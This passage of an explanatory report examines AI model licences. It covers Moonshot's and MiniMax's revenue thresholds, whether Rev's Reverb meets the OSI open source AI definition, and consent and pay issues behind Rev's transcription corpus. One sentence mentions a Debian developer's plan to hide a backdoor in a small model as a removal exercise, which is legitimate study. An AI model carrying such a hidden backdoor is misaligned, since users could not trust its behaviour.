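The hosting firm could earn its whole $19 million from K3 and owe Moonshot nothing, while the cloud provider must negotiate before its first sale. That's because Moonshot counts all of a company's income, including from storage or advertising. Total revenue indicates a company's size and roughly what it could afford to pay, but not how much it has gained from the model.

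MiniMax's way of counting looks fairer, but the licence doesn't define "product". If the cloud provider adds M3 to a catalogue of a hundred models, the product could be access to M3 or the whole catalogue. If it is the whole catalogue, and that already earns more than $20 million, the provider would need authorization from the first day.

A company's total revenue is also much easier to check than its revenue from a model, because it usually appears in the annual accounts. A cloud provider can sell a model as part of a package and decide how much of the price to attribute to the model. Moonshot has already run into this difficulty in its talks with the large American cloud companies. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reports that the parties had not settled which revenue to share, what usage data Moonshot would receive or how to audit the tokens sold. Counting total revenue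 also makes large hosts negotiate before they have built a business on the model.

The disadvantage is that the amount a firm owes can jump at the threshold. Suppose the hosting firm's revenue grows from $19 million to $21 million, still entirely from K3, and it agrees to pay Moonshot 30% of that revenue, the most Moonshot has reportedly sought from large customers. The firm would pay $6.3 million and keep $14.7 million, less than the $19 million it had before it grew. It might negotiate a lower rate, since the licence does not set one, but its customers would already be relying on the service. The firm would also pass the threshold immediately if a larger company bought it, because the revenue of affiliates counts.

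Huxiu compares these licences to the one for Unreal Engine, which game developers can use for free until a game's revenue passes a certain sum. The comparison fits M3 better than K3, because under Unreal's licence even a large studio owes no royalties on a game that earns less than that.

### Why developers want a share

Training a model of K3's size is very expensive, but anyone with enough hardware can sell inference from the published weights without having paid for the training. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them charging Moonshot's prices. Under an MIT licence, Moonshot would have had no claim on other providers' sales.

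Interconnected, a technology blog, gives a plausible account of why Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, while its open models made the company well known abroad. Moonshot also lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted K3, and had to pause new sign-ups after the launch. It needed other companies to host the model, so charging them made more sense than withholding the weights.

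Software companies had made the same complaint about cloud providers for years. Huxiu points out that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp changed their licences after cloud companies began selling hosted versions of their open source products. Mistral gave a similar reason for introducing the licence that Rev adapted.

MiniMax was also concerned that some hosts were serving poor versions of its models. Ryan Lee, its head of developer relations, wrote on X that some had compressed the model too heavily or formatted its input wrongly, that others had quietly substituted a different one, and that users then blamed MiniMax. A user quoted the post on MiniMax's Hugging Face page, where Lee commented that some of his colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all, and that the restrictive licence was the best result he could get.

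His explanation makes the M2.7 licence easier to understand, but it doesn't really justify a ban on all commercial use. A firm that runs the model on its own machines to draft reports doesn't harm MiniMax's reputation. Users in the same discussion suggested enforcing the trademark instead, so that only hosts who met certain standards could sell a service under the MiniMax name. That would have dealt with bad hosting without restricting anyone else, though it would not have brought in money from good hosts.

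It is still unclear how much these licences earn. In August, China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot was in early talks, seeking up to 30% of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's K3-related revenue. Huxiu lists two confirmed deals, one with the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International and one with the American host DigitalOcean, which gets technical help and early access to future models as well as the right to sell K3.

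The number of hosts above the $20 million threshold depends on the market. Interconnected calls the figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models earns more than that. But SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of tokens, had total revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. In China, the condition therefore mainly affects the cloud divisions of very large companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

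DeepSeek and Zhipu make money without such a condition. On the day DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence, it raised the peak price of its API from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that other hosts could not match its costs, though the higher price makes it easier for them to compete. Zhipu earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from installing models on customers' premises. In early 2026 it raised API prices by 83%, and usage still grew by 400%. Both companies may be better placed than Moonshot, which was short of computing power, to compete with other companies that host their models.

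### Objections from users

Much of the anger over M2.7 was about uncertainty over what its licence allowed. One Hugging Face user wrote that they liked the model but could not risk depending on it, because a project that earned even one cent might break the terms. In reply to such worries, Lee said that personal use was free and that companies would not necessarily have to pay. Other users answered that only the licence text counted, since an employee's assurance in a forum might not bind the company. The licence now lists permitted free uses, but the version they were discussing did not, so MiniMax seems to have added the list later.

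MiniMax's licence for M2.7 restricts use of the model and its derivatives but, unlike Rev's, places no express limits on outputs. A few lines of code written with the model's help are not obviously a derivative of the model. Another user therefore went too far in arguing that if someone fixed a Linux bug with M2.7, every company that uses Linux commercially would break the licence. Volunteers might still avoid M2.7 over this worry, since few of them could afford legal advice.

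Even large companies describe the terms inconsistently. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* labels MiniMax's model "ready for non-commercial use", although MiniMax lets small businesses use it commercially. NVIDIA may have been describing only its own trial service. The label for Alibaba's flagship model, by contrast, is looser than Alibaba's licence. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) labels a compressed copy of the model ready for commercial use under NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement. Unless Alibaba consented, NVIDIA cannot waive Alibaba's conditions, so a large host that read only the label could commit an expensive breach.

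Commercial limits are harder to follow when developers combine models. A start-up with $15 million in revenue that merged a Liquid AI model with one under the MIT licence would need a paid licence for the result, because Liquid AI's limit applies to derivatives. A merger of two restricted models would have to meet both sets of conditions, which define commercial use and count revenue differently. *The New Frontier of AI Licensing* (2026) describes an automated tool for finding such conflicts. The tool's developers studied 82 AI licences and applied it to more than 2.2 million models on Hugging Face.

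Some restrictions apply regardless of revenue. MiniMax's licences for M2.7 and M3 forbid any military use. Users pointed out that this is incompatible with the GPL, a widely used free software licence that does not let people add their own restrictions. For its video model H3, MiniMax excluded the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the standard licence. Huxiu reports that the company attributed the US exclusion to a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios.

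Requiring a contract also creates a political risk for hosts. An American company can download DeepSeek V4-Pro and sell access to it without dealing with DeepSeek. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban this, because downloading weights might count as receiving information. But a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot is a business transaction with a Chinese company, which the US government has clearer powers to block. If the government sanctioned Moonshot, a large American host could lose the right to sell K3 even though it still had the weights on its own machines.

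## Does a non-commercial release count as open source AI?

Under the usual definition of open source, a licence cannot limit commercial use. That rules out Rev's ban on business use and the milder terms that Moonshot and MiniMax set for large companies. Rev could remove this obstacle by changing its licence. It is harder to decide whether a model can be open source while its training data stays private, and people who have spent decades on free software disagree.

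### The ban on commercial limits

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, approves software licences that meet the ten conditions of its Open Source Definition, which it adapted from the Debian project's guidelines for its free operating system. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) bars licences from discriminating against any person or group (condition 5) or restricting use of the program "in a specific field of endeavor" (condition 6), such as business or genetic research. The OSI included condition 6 mainly to prevent "license traps" that keep out commercial users.

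Rev's licence breaks condition 6 because it allows research but not business use. Revenue thresholds conflict with condition 5 because they treat companies differently according to their size. Alibaba's special rule for AI work assistants singles out a field. A developer may still charge for open source software, but cannot stop a buyer from giving it away or a competitor from selling it.

At a conference in October 2024, an audience member asked the OSI's board about licences with user or revenue limits (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). Pamela Chestek, a board member, answered that such licences defeat the purpose of the definition, which is to let people adopt software knowing immediately that they have all the freedoms they need. A charity that wants to caption its videos can rely on an approved licence without legal advice, but under Rev's licence it first has to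 work out what a "Non-Production Environment" is.

Chestek also said such licences were "free-riding on the concept of open source". This is a little harsh on Rev, which gives researchers a lot for free, but she objected to the name, not the business model. She took the same view of AI. If a system has a commercial limit, she said, "that's just not open source", and there is no need to check what the developer disclosed about the data.

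### A definition for AI

Condition 2 of the Open Source Definition requires source code in the form that a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. For ordinary software, that is the text programmers write. For a trained model, it could be the weights, because people often adapt a model by training it further, or the data and code that produced the weights.

The OSI answered this question with the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), published on 28 October 2024, 25 days after Rev released Reverb. Rev could not have checked Reverb against the final text, but the rule against excluding businesses was already about 25 years old. Sayeed Choudhury, another board member, called the OSAID stable but not permanent. The OSI still listed version 1.0 in December 2026, when it posted *ATO 2026* (2026), a page about a talk on the state of open source AI.

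Under the Open Source Initiative's text, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply three kinds of material:

- Data information, which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It must cover the data's provenance and characteristics, how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any part that is public or for sale.
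- Code, meaning the complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, under an approved licence.
- Parameters, such as the weights, under approved terms.

These requirements also apply to anything called an open source model or open source weights, so a developer cannot avoid the data requirement by releasing only the weights.

The OSI does not require developers to publish all their data. In *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, it sorts training data into four classes, and what developers must share depends on the class.

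| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Data that others can inspect while it remains available | Give full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, perhaps for a fee | Give full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Non-public data that the developer cannot share "for explainable reasons", such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

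For unshareable medical data, the description should allow a hospital to create a dataset with an identical structure from its own patients' records.

### Reverb against the checklist

The table applies the OSAID to Reverb's speech recognition model. The last column shows what would change if Rev put the weights under Apache 2.0 and did nothing else.

| Requirement | Reverb as released | With Apache 2.0 on the weights |
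|---|---|---|
| Use for any purpose | No | Yes |
| Study | In part: weights and code, but not the data | In part |
| Modify for any purpose | No: users may modify it, but only for permitted uses | Yes |
| Share for any purpose | No: only with Rev's limits attached | Yes |
| Data: provenance and selection | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Data: scope and characteristics | General phrases, and the hours in each transcript style | The same |
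| Data: labelling | The two styles, with examples | The same |
| Data: processing and filtering | An outline of the method | The same |
| Data: where to get public or purchasable parts | No list | No list |
| Code for preparing the data | None listed | None listed |
| Code for training | Yes, poorly documented | Yes, poorly documented |
| Code for running and testing | Yes | Yes |
| Weights on approved terms | No | Yes |

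Rev's model weights are much easier to study than its training data. Rev's own figures for the model's size differ. Bhandari and colleagues put it at about 280 million parameters, while Rev's announcement put it at about 600 million. Anyone can settle this by downloading the weights and counting the parameters, but nobody outside Rev can check that the corpus contains 200,000 hours or find out how many of those hours are podcasts.

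### Would an Apache licence be enough?

An Apache licence would give users all the legal rights the OSAID requires. Rev's contact form would then matter little, because anyone who downloaded the weights could repost them.

The description of the data would still fall short. Bhandari and colleagues describe the speech recognition corpus in about 160 words, without a breakdown by subject or accent. They also don't explain how Rev chose these recordings from its much larger library, or how poorly a transcript had to match its audio before Rev discarded it.

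Under the OSAID's general test, Rev could reasonably argue that a skilled person does not need all this. The model's design is fairly standard, its configuration file comes with the weights, and the training script is public. Another transcription company with 200,000 hours of its own recordings, transcribed in both styles, could probably train something comparable from what Rev has published. But the OSAID also lists items that the description "must include", and provenance is one of them. An earlier draft, *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems*, listed much the same items as things the description "may include", so Reverb would have had a better chance under that wording.

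The published code also falls short of the OSAID, which requires code that fully specifies how the developer processed and filtered the data. Bhandari and colleagues describe their package only as "inference and evaluation code". It includes a training script, but the README lists nothing for aligning and filtering the transcripts. For the diarization models, Rev would also have to account for the data used to train the pyannote models it started from.

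Reverb would therefore probably not meet the OSAID even with an Apache licence. But private data alone does not disqualify a model under the OSAID, so Rev could fill these gaps without releasing any recordings. It would need to publish its filtering scripts, the instructions it gave transcribers, an account of how it chose the recordings, and a breakdown of the corpus by subject, accent and year.

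It is unclear how much description would be enough. While drafting the OSAID, the OSI wrote in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that Falcon, a language model from Abu Dhabi, would fail even with an open licence because its developer did not share data information. The OSI's later FAQ lists Falcon among the models that would probably pass if their legal terms changed. The OSI calls these results a learning exercise and does not review individual systems, so Rev could not ask it for a ruling.

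### Is commercial secrecy a good enough reason?

Most of Rev's corpus probably belongs in the unshareable class, because customers sent Rev their recordings to be transcribed, not published. But one corpus can contain data from several classes. Some of what Rev transcribes is already public, including the 158 hours of earnings calls it released as test sets. If the training corpus contains similar calls or published podcasts, Rev should list them and say where to find the audio, even if it keeps its own transcripts private.

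Bhandari and colleagues give no reason for withholding the corpus. Rev may want to protect its customers' privacy, or to keep an advantage over competitors, who could train on the corpus if Rev published it.

The OSI's explanations support the privacy reason much more clearly. It wants open source AI to exist in fields where developers "cannot" legally share data, and its examples are medical records, copyright, Indigenous knowledge and uncertainty about the law in other countries. In each case, something other than the developer's own interests prevents sharing. The OSI also lists "all legally shareable data" among the things people need to modify a system. If Rev owned a recording outright and everyone in it had agreed to publication, competition would be its only reason to withhold the recording, and these explanations rule out that reason.

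A company could find some support for the opposite view. The OSI's post on data information mentions "secrets" among the legal problems with distributing data, although this may mean other people's secrets, such as those in a customer's confidential meeting. The OSAID also doesn't explicitly require developers to publish data they own. A company might argue that data it refuses to license is not open, public or obtainable, and so must be unshareable. But any company could then make its data unshareable by refusing to share it, which can't be what the OSI intended.

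The same post discusses a model trained on data licensed from Reddit. The OSI would accept it if another developer could build a substantially equivalent model using Reddit data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. So a model trained on data from an exclusive commercial deal can still qualify if others can find a substitute for that data.

Reverb has no obvious substitute of that kind. GigaSpeech, at 10,000 hours, is a twentieth the size of Rev's corpus. At Rev's list price of $1.99 a minute, human transcripts for 200,000 hours would cost about $24 million, and the buyer would still need the recordings. The draft OSAID referred to rebuilding a system with "the same or similar data", but the final version omits those words and refers to what a skilled person could build. This suggests that the test concerns knowledge rather than money, so the cost alone would probably not disqualify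 Reverb.

### Should open source AI require open data?

The OSI argues that requiring all training data to be open would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche. It points to The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia family of language models. The Pile went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, though it appears to be legal to share in Japan. Under such a requirement, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, or might have stopped being open source when the dataset went offline. Some training methods create no dataset. In federated learning, for example, a model learns from data that stays on many separate devices.

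The OSI also relied on groups of volunteers, who rated training and data-processing code as more important for modifying a system than the data itself. The OSI compares its approach to its rule for software, which makes it possible for others to reproduce a program exactly but does not require the developer to ensure that they can. Other organizations can set stricter standards.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), whose definition of free software supplied the OSAID's four freedoms, is stricter. In October 2024, it took the preliminary position that training data and the related scripts must also respect those freedoms, according to its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024). The FSF's slides for FOSDEM, a free software conference, add that users should be able to retrain a system from scratch, not just train it further. According to FOSS Force, one reason for requiring access to the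 training data is that users otherwise cannot know whether it is free.

The FSF accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records. FOSS Force (2025) reports that the FSF would still call the system "nonfree", but might find its use "ethically excusable" if the system did a specialized job vital to society, the software was free, and users had a reasonable way to retrain the system. The FSF kept to this approach in April 2026. According to Slashdot, a technology news site, it criticized licences that ban particular harmful uses, partly because they do not require developers to supply "complete training inputs". By the FSF's standard, Reverb would be nonfree even with an Apache licence and a perfect description of the corpus.

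The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software projects, is less certain. Its committee on AI coding tools published its hopes for them in October 2024, in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024). Six days later, in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* on the Conservancy's blog, Kühn (2024) objected that the OSAID does not let the public reproduce how developers built a system. He criticised the OSI for deciding that a definition was pointless if no existing system could meet it.

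Kühn considers freely licensed public training data the ideal, but he does not know whether it is the only acceptable option. He expects a good answer to take at least a decade, so he wanted the OSI to republish the OSAID as "recommendations". He worried that the OSI would find it almost impossible to tighten the rules once companies had relied on version 1.0. His concern about timing is fair even if the OSI is right about data.

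Debian has not taken a position. In April 2025, the Debian developer Mo Zhou proposed in *General Resolution* (2025) that a model released without its original training data should not count as free software, even under a free licence. The proposal would have kept such models out of the main section of Debian's archive. Debian acknowledged in an appendix that these models might still meet the OSAID. In *Counter-Proposal* (2025), another developer also demanded that a model's makers obtain their training works legally and honour every licence on them.

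Zhou withdrew his proposal in May, before any vote. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he wrote that the community was not ready and that he first needed to find out which existing packages the rule would affect. He also planned to hide a backdoor in a small model and ask people to remove it by editing only the weights. Debian's next major vote on AI, described in *General Resolution* (2026), was about whether contributors may use AI tools in their Debian work, not about training data.

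### How much can people do without the data?

Much of this disagreement depends on what people can do with weights alone. The OSPO Alliance (2025), which promotes open source offices within organizations, recorded a complaint in its slides on the OSAID that the definition is too strict. People have made thousands of versions of Meta's Llama models without the training code, so, on this view, even the code is unnecessary.

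Reverb's users provide some evidence for both sides. crossdelenna, the Hugging Face user who asked how to adapt Reverb, had previously trained Whisper further on about 30 hours of his own recordings, without needing OpenAI's training data, and he reported that it "worked beautifully". But someone apparently from Rev replied that the company had tried to adapt its own model to particular uses and was "not always very successful", because improving it on one type of audio tended to make it worse overall. A common remedy is to mix some of the original training data with the new material, which only Rev can do with Reverb.

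The case for open data is stronger for studying a model. A developer on the Debian mailing list (2025) accepted that weights are enough for some modifications, but objected that he could not tell from them how people had built the model or "what choices were made in labeling". These choices matter a great deal for Reverb, since much of its lead on the earnings calls probably comes from its transcribers' conventions.

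The OSI's own example also supports its critics' case. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the OSI praises a study of Olmo, an open language model, in which researchers inserted new information into the training data and observed how the model memorized or forgot it. The OSI writes that the study was possible only because Olmo is open source AI. But the researchers used the full training dataset, which the OSAID does not always require, and they could not have done the study with only a detailed description of the data.

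The OSI has also compared its approach to the free software movement's tolerance of programs that depend on a proprietary system's libraries. A critic on its forum replied, in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, that people can still run and check a free text editor on Apple's operating system, whereas a model's output depends fundamentally on its training data. The comparison seems weak, because replacing a library usually leaves a program doing the same job, but Reverb would write different words if Rev replaced the verbatim transcripts in its training data with edited ones.

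This doesn't mean that Rev should publish its customers' recordings. The FSF doesn't ask for that either; it would simply call the system nonfree. The two sides could agree on what Rev should release and still disagree about what to call it. An advantage of the OSI's approach is that it gives companies with private data a reason to describe it properly. If only fully open data counted, documenting a corpus it could never publish would not help Rev meet the definition.

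The looser rule could also remove a reason for companies to publish data they are free to share. *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), from the European think tank Open Future, suggests that this depends on how much shareable data developers are holding back. Open data is at least feasible on a large scale for speech, since Ai2, an American research institute, released a pool of training data with its OLMoASR models.

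### Scales of openness

Open Future prefers a standard with several levels. The Linux Foundation published one in 2024, called the Model Openness Framework. The lowest of its three classes requires the model's architecture, final weights and basic documentation. The middle class adds the code for training, testing and running the model, and the highest adds the training data. In every class, developers must release the required components under open licences.

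Reverb does not qualify for even the lowest class, because its weights are not under an open licence. Licence aside, it would come close to the middle class: it has weights, a paper, training and evaluation code, and public test sets, but its data documentation is thin. With an Apache licence and better data documentation, it could plausibly reach the middle class.

Rating openness on a scale is more informative than a pass or fail, because it shows which changes would make the most difference. The OSI instead chose a single standard so that people could tell whether a system complies. A buyer or regulator may need a yes-or-no answer, and a company with a low rating could still advertise its model as "open".

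### What Rev calls it

Rev used the term "open source" freely. Bhandari and colleagues wrote that the company was "open-sourcing" its Reverb models "for non-commercial use", and Harris praised Reverb's "commitment to openness" in a post that also offered businesses a proprietary licence. The announcement disclosed the restriction, but someone who read only the headline could have missed it and built a commercial product on Reverb.

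On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a person posting on Rev's behalf announced a new speech recognition model, released "as open source". Another user quoted Rev's sentence about the non-commercial licence and replied, "That is not open source." Rev kept using the term. In December 2024, after the OSAID had come out, del Rio announced the Spanglish model as the first open source model of its kind.

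The OSI can do little about this except object in public. Kühn points out that it never secured a trademark on "open source", and Chestek said that it relies on "communal shaming" by people like the Hacker News user. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, Schneier (2024) criticized the OSAID itself as too lenient and suggested a different name, "open weights", for models released without their training data.

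By September 2026, politicians and large companies were debating the merits of open-weight models, and the OSI responded with an article distinguishing open weights from open source AI. The article describes open weights as an improvement on closed models because people can run them on their own machines and adapt them with their own data. Open source AI also includes the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it.

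Reverb does not fit neatly into either group. According to the OSI's article, open-weight models share only their weights, but Rev also published code for training and testing. The article also presents open weights as a way to avoid dependence on one provider, yet a business that wants to use Reverb still has to buy a licence from Rev. "Open weights for non-commercial use, with open source code" would be an accurate description. In the European Union, the wording can matter legally as well as for publicity, because the law exempts some open source models from certain duties and applies its own test of which models qualify.

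## Whose recordings and whose work are in the corpus?

Bhandari and colleagues say little about where the recordings in Reverb's corpus came from, who made them, or what those people agreed to. Rev's contracts, its help pages and press reports about its transcribers provide some of this information.

A journalist might have interviewed a nurse about her hospital in 2021 and uploaded the recording to Rev, where a freelancer typed it up. Rev could then have added the recording and transcript to its corpus, trained Reverb on them and published the weights, and a stranger could have downloaded the model in October 2024. Nobody outside Rev can tell whether this happened to any real interview, but it fits the way Rev does business.

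| Person or company | What they agreed to | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The interview, and perhaps its publication | Whether anyone told her about Rev or about training |
| Journalist | Rev's terms of service in 2021 | Whether those terms allowed training, or the release of a trained model |
| Freelancer | A confidentiality agreement and a rate per minute of audio | Whether the contract mentioned training |
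| Rev | To transcribe the recording under its own terms | How it chose recordings for the corpus, and whether it checked what speakers had agreed to |
| Stranger | Rev's non-commercial licence | Whose voices and transcripts trained the model |

### The person speaking

The nurse has no contract with Rev, so Rev relies on the journalist to deal with her. Rev's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the part of its customer contract that covers personal data, treats the customer as the "controller", who decides why and how to use the data, and Rev as the "processor", which acts on the customer's behalf. The customer warrants (formally promises) that it has taken every step the law requires for Rev to receive and process the data, including giving any notices and obtaining any consents. This version dates from February 2026, so the journalist may have signed different terms in 2021.

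The arrangement is practical because Rev never meets the nurse. But the journalist promises to do only what the law requires, which may be very little. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that the US federal Wiretap Act generally allows people to record a conversation if one participant consents, and the journalist is a participant. Where no stricter law applied, he could keep his promise to Rev without telling the nurse about Rev. If he did ask her permission, he probably asked to record the interview, not to train a model on her voice.

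The recordings might also include employees, witnesses, complainants, students and relatives, whom Rev's addendum lists among the people whose data customers may upload. Its entry for sensitive data and any extra safeguards is "None", although customers decide what to upload and Rev also sells its services to hospitals' lawyers and the police.

If the nurse later found out and wrote to Rev, it would probably refer her back to the journalist. Rev's *Privacy Policy* (2026) does not cover audio that Rev processes for customers, and it directs people to the customer. Under the addendum, Rev must tell the customer about her request and help if the customer asks. It must also destroy personal data if the customer requests this in writing, unless the law requires it to keep the data, but the nurse cannot give that instruction herself.

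The audio editing service Descript sends files to Rev when its users order human transcription, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit that advises journalists on security. A podcaster could therefore have recordings at Rev without having opened an account there. It is not documented whether Rev trains on files from such partners.

### What customers agreed to

Rev says on its support page *AI Training Opt-Out* that its terms of service allow it to use customer content to continuously train its speech recognition and other AI models, but not generative AI. It uses the data "perpetually", even after someone stops being a customer, and says it does so anonymously. Good Tape, a rival transcription service with an obvious interest in making Rev's terms sound bad, says they claim a perpetual, worldwide licence to customers' content.

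Rev does not explain what it means by "anonymously". It could remove the journalist's name and account number from the file, but the recording might still include the nurse giving her own name and her hospital's. Otter.ai, which makes a meeting transcription tool, was more explicit. It told the Freedom of the Press Foundation that its training data may contain information that identifies people, but that it separates the data from users' account details. Rev may mean much the same thing.

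Training also seems hard to reconcile with the addendum, in which Rev promises to process personal data "solely to fulfill its obligations to Customer" and gives the purpose as providing its services. Training a model that strangers can download is not obviously a service to the journalist. Rev could answer that better models produce better transcripts for everyone. It could also say that the customer agreed to training in the main terms, but the addendum prevails if the two conflict. Finally, Rev could argue that the addendum does not apply because anonymous data is not personal data, but this argument is weak for a recording in which the speaker introduces herself.

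The journalist's position depends mostly on the terms in force in 2021, the year of the interview. Rev says it updated its terms in 2023, told users by email, and has since updated the terms again. Its support page does not include the older wording or describe what the 2023 update changed, and Bhandari and colleagues do not date the recordings in the corpus. By 2021, Rev was already training models on tens of thousands of hours of its own audio. Its earlier terms may have allowed this, and the 2023 update may only have made that clearer, or the update may have given Rev new rights.

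In a February 2024 post, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, warned AI companies about quietly changing their terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024). Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) reports that the FTC was concerned about companies that start using consumers' data for AI training and tell them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) takes the warning to mean that a company cannot drop earlier privacy commitments on its own and needs consent to apply new terms to old data.

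Rev emailed users about its update, so the update differed from the quiet changes the FTC described. If Rev ever made customers a stricter promise, an email might still not be enough for files they had uploaded under it. The email went to people with accounts, so the nurse would not have received it.

### Opting out

Rev's statements about who can opt out of having their data used for training do not match. Its support page offers the opt-out to Enterprise and Unlimited customers. But in *Your Data Stays Yours*, a post on Rev's blog for lawyers, Rice (2025) writes that "you can opt out at any time", without mentioning a plan. The Freedom of the Press Foundation also reports that customers can opt out by email and mentions no such limit.

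Rice may have been thinking of large law firms, many of which would have an eligible plan. Rev may also have changed its policy, or may grant requests from smaller customers without advertising that it does. A freelance journalist who relied on the blog post could easily be ineligible on a cheaper plan, so he should get written confirmation before uploading anything sensitive.

Even a successful opt-out is fairly narrow. Rev's staff apply it by hand and email the customer when done. The opt-out keeps the customer's content out of training data, but it does not delete the files or remove the training clause from the contract. Rev does not promise to retrain models already trained on the content, and the Reverb weights from 2024 would not change if the journalist opted out today.

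### "Not shared with any third party"

On the support page, Rev also describes its speech recognition and other AI models as proprietary and "not shared with or disclosed to any third party", citing its terms of service. This is difficult to reconcile with Reverb, whose weights anyone can download after accepting Rev's licence.

The simplest explanation is probably that Rev is referring only to the models that run its customer services and that Reverb is a separate research release, although Rev also used the Reverb name for its paid service. Rev may also have wanted to reassure customers that nobody else receives their files. Rice words that promise more carefully, saying that customers' data stays in Rev's "secure environment" and does not train other companies' models. Publishing the weights is consistent with her promise as long as nobody can recover the recordings from them.

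A third possibility is that Rev left recordings covered by these terms out of Reverb's corpus. Bhandari and colleagues do not rule this out, but it seems less likely, because Rev's main source of transcribed speech is its transcription business. Alternatively, whoever wrote the support page may not have had Reverb in mind.

None of this shows that Rev broke a promise. But a customer who read the support page would reasonably conclude that a model trained on their files would stay inside the company. Rev could clear this up by adding a sentence to the page saying that it has published some models and whether it used customers' files to train them.

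### The people who typed the transcripts

Rev's freelancers, whom it calls Revvers, also contributed to the corpus. Their pay became the subject of a public dispute in November 2019, when Rev cut its base rate from 45 to 30 cents per minute of audio. Del Valle, a journalist who had briefly worked for Rev, wrote about the change in *At Rev, a Pattern of Low Pay and Opaque Policies* (2019). Customers were paying $1 a minute, of which Rev kept roughly half. One mother told Del Valle that her weekly earnings had fallen from between $230 and $250 to about $130. An anonymous worker quoted in Gizmodo's *Transcription Platform Rev Slashes Minimum Pay for Workers* said Rev had announced the cut on an internal forum two days before it took effect, and that many people found out only when they logged on.

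In *The Full Story*, Rev's founder, Chicola (2019), replied that the company had cut pay by up to 33% on the easiest jobs and raised it by up to 45% on harder ones, leaving average pay unchanged. He apologized for the short notice and for misjudging how people would react. He said fewer than 1% of Rev's 50,000 active freelancers were vocal critics.

Chicola's average and the mother's loss can both be accurate, because a person who mostly took easy files would lose money even if the average across all jobs stayed the same. According to Del Valle, the most experienced transcribers had near-exclusive access to the clearest recordings, so some of Rev's longest-serving transcribers may have lost the most.

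Chicola also rejected a claim that freelancers earned $4.50 an hour, saying that Rev paid by the job and many skilled transcribers made $15 an hour or more. Both figures are possible at the new minimum of $18 per hour of audio. Someone who took four hours to type an hour of audio earned $4.50 an hour, while someone who finished in 72 minutes earned $15. Few people could type an hour of conversation that quickly from scratch, but Rev gave its freelancers a machine draft to correct.

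Freelancers would have earned between $3.6 million and $5.4 million for transcribing the 200,000 hours in the corpus at 30 to 45 cents a minute. Customers would have paid Rev $12 million for the same transcripts at $1 a minute. These figures are rough because rates varied and Rev paid extra for some work, but customers' fees would easily have covered the freelancers' pay.

Neither Chicola nor Del Valle discusses whether freelancers agreed to let Rev train models on their transcripts. Chicola credits Rev's technology, including the machine drafts, with raising productivity and effective hourly earnings by over 20% in three years, so freelancers did get something back from the models. One South African transcriber he quotes expected AI to leave people with only the harder files, and freelancers who corrected the drafts may have been helping to bring that about.

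### What the transcribers heard

The 2019 dispute also drew attention to the recordings customers uploaded. The Verge spoke to more than a dozen freelancers and saw forum screenshots confirming that Rev had given workers descriptions of sexual assault, violent police body camera footage, interviews about murders and emergency calls about dying people. Workers complained that Rev had not warned them. The callers and victims in such recordings had even less say than the nurse over where their voices went. There is no evidence about whether Rev put any of these files in its corpus.

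The online magazine OneZero found that until 2018 any Rev freelancer could download customers' files, even without taking the job, according to a summary by Slator, a news site for the language industry. In October 2018, Rev told freelancers that it was removing downloads because of "recent breaches of our confidentiality agreement". Rev had never announced these breaches publicly. In another OneZero article, cited by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a transcriber describes a journalist who used a prisoner's name throughout an interview and then promised that parts of it would be anonymous or off the record.

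Rev's spokesperson told Slator that transcribers need access to do their work, that all sign nondisclosure agreements, and that they could no longer download or save files. Rev makes the same points on its security page and adds that transcribers cannot open recordings assigned to others. These are sensible protections against leaks, but they do not limit what Rev itself may do with a finished transcript or help a speaker who never agreed to have a third person listen.

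### Lawsuits by people on the recordings

In the United States, people recorded by someone else have started to sue transcription companies. None of the suits described here is against Rev, but they test whether a company can leave it to its customers to get consent.

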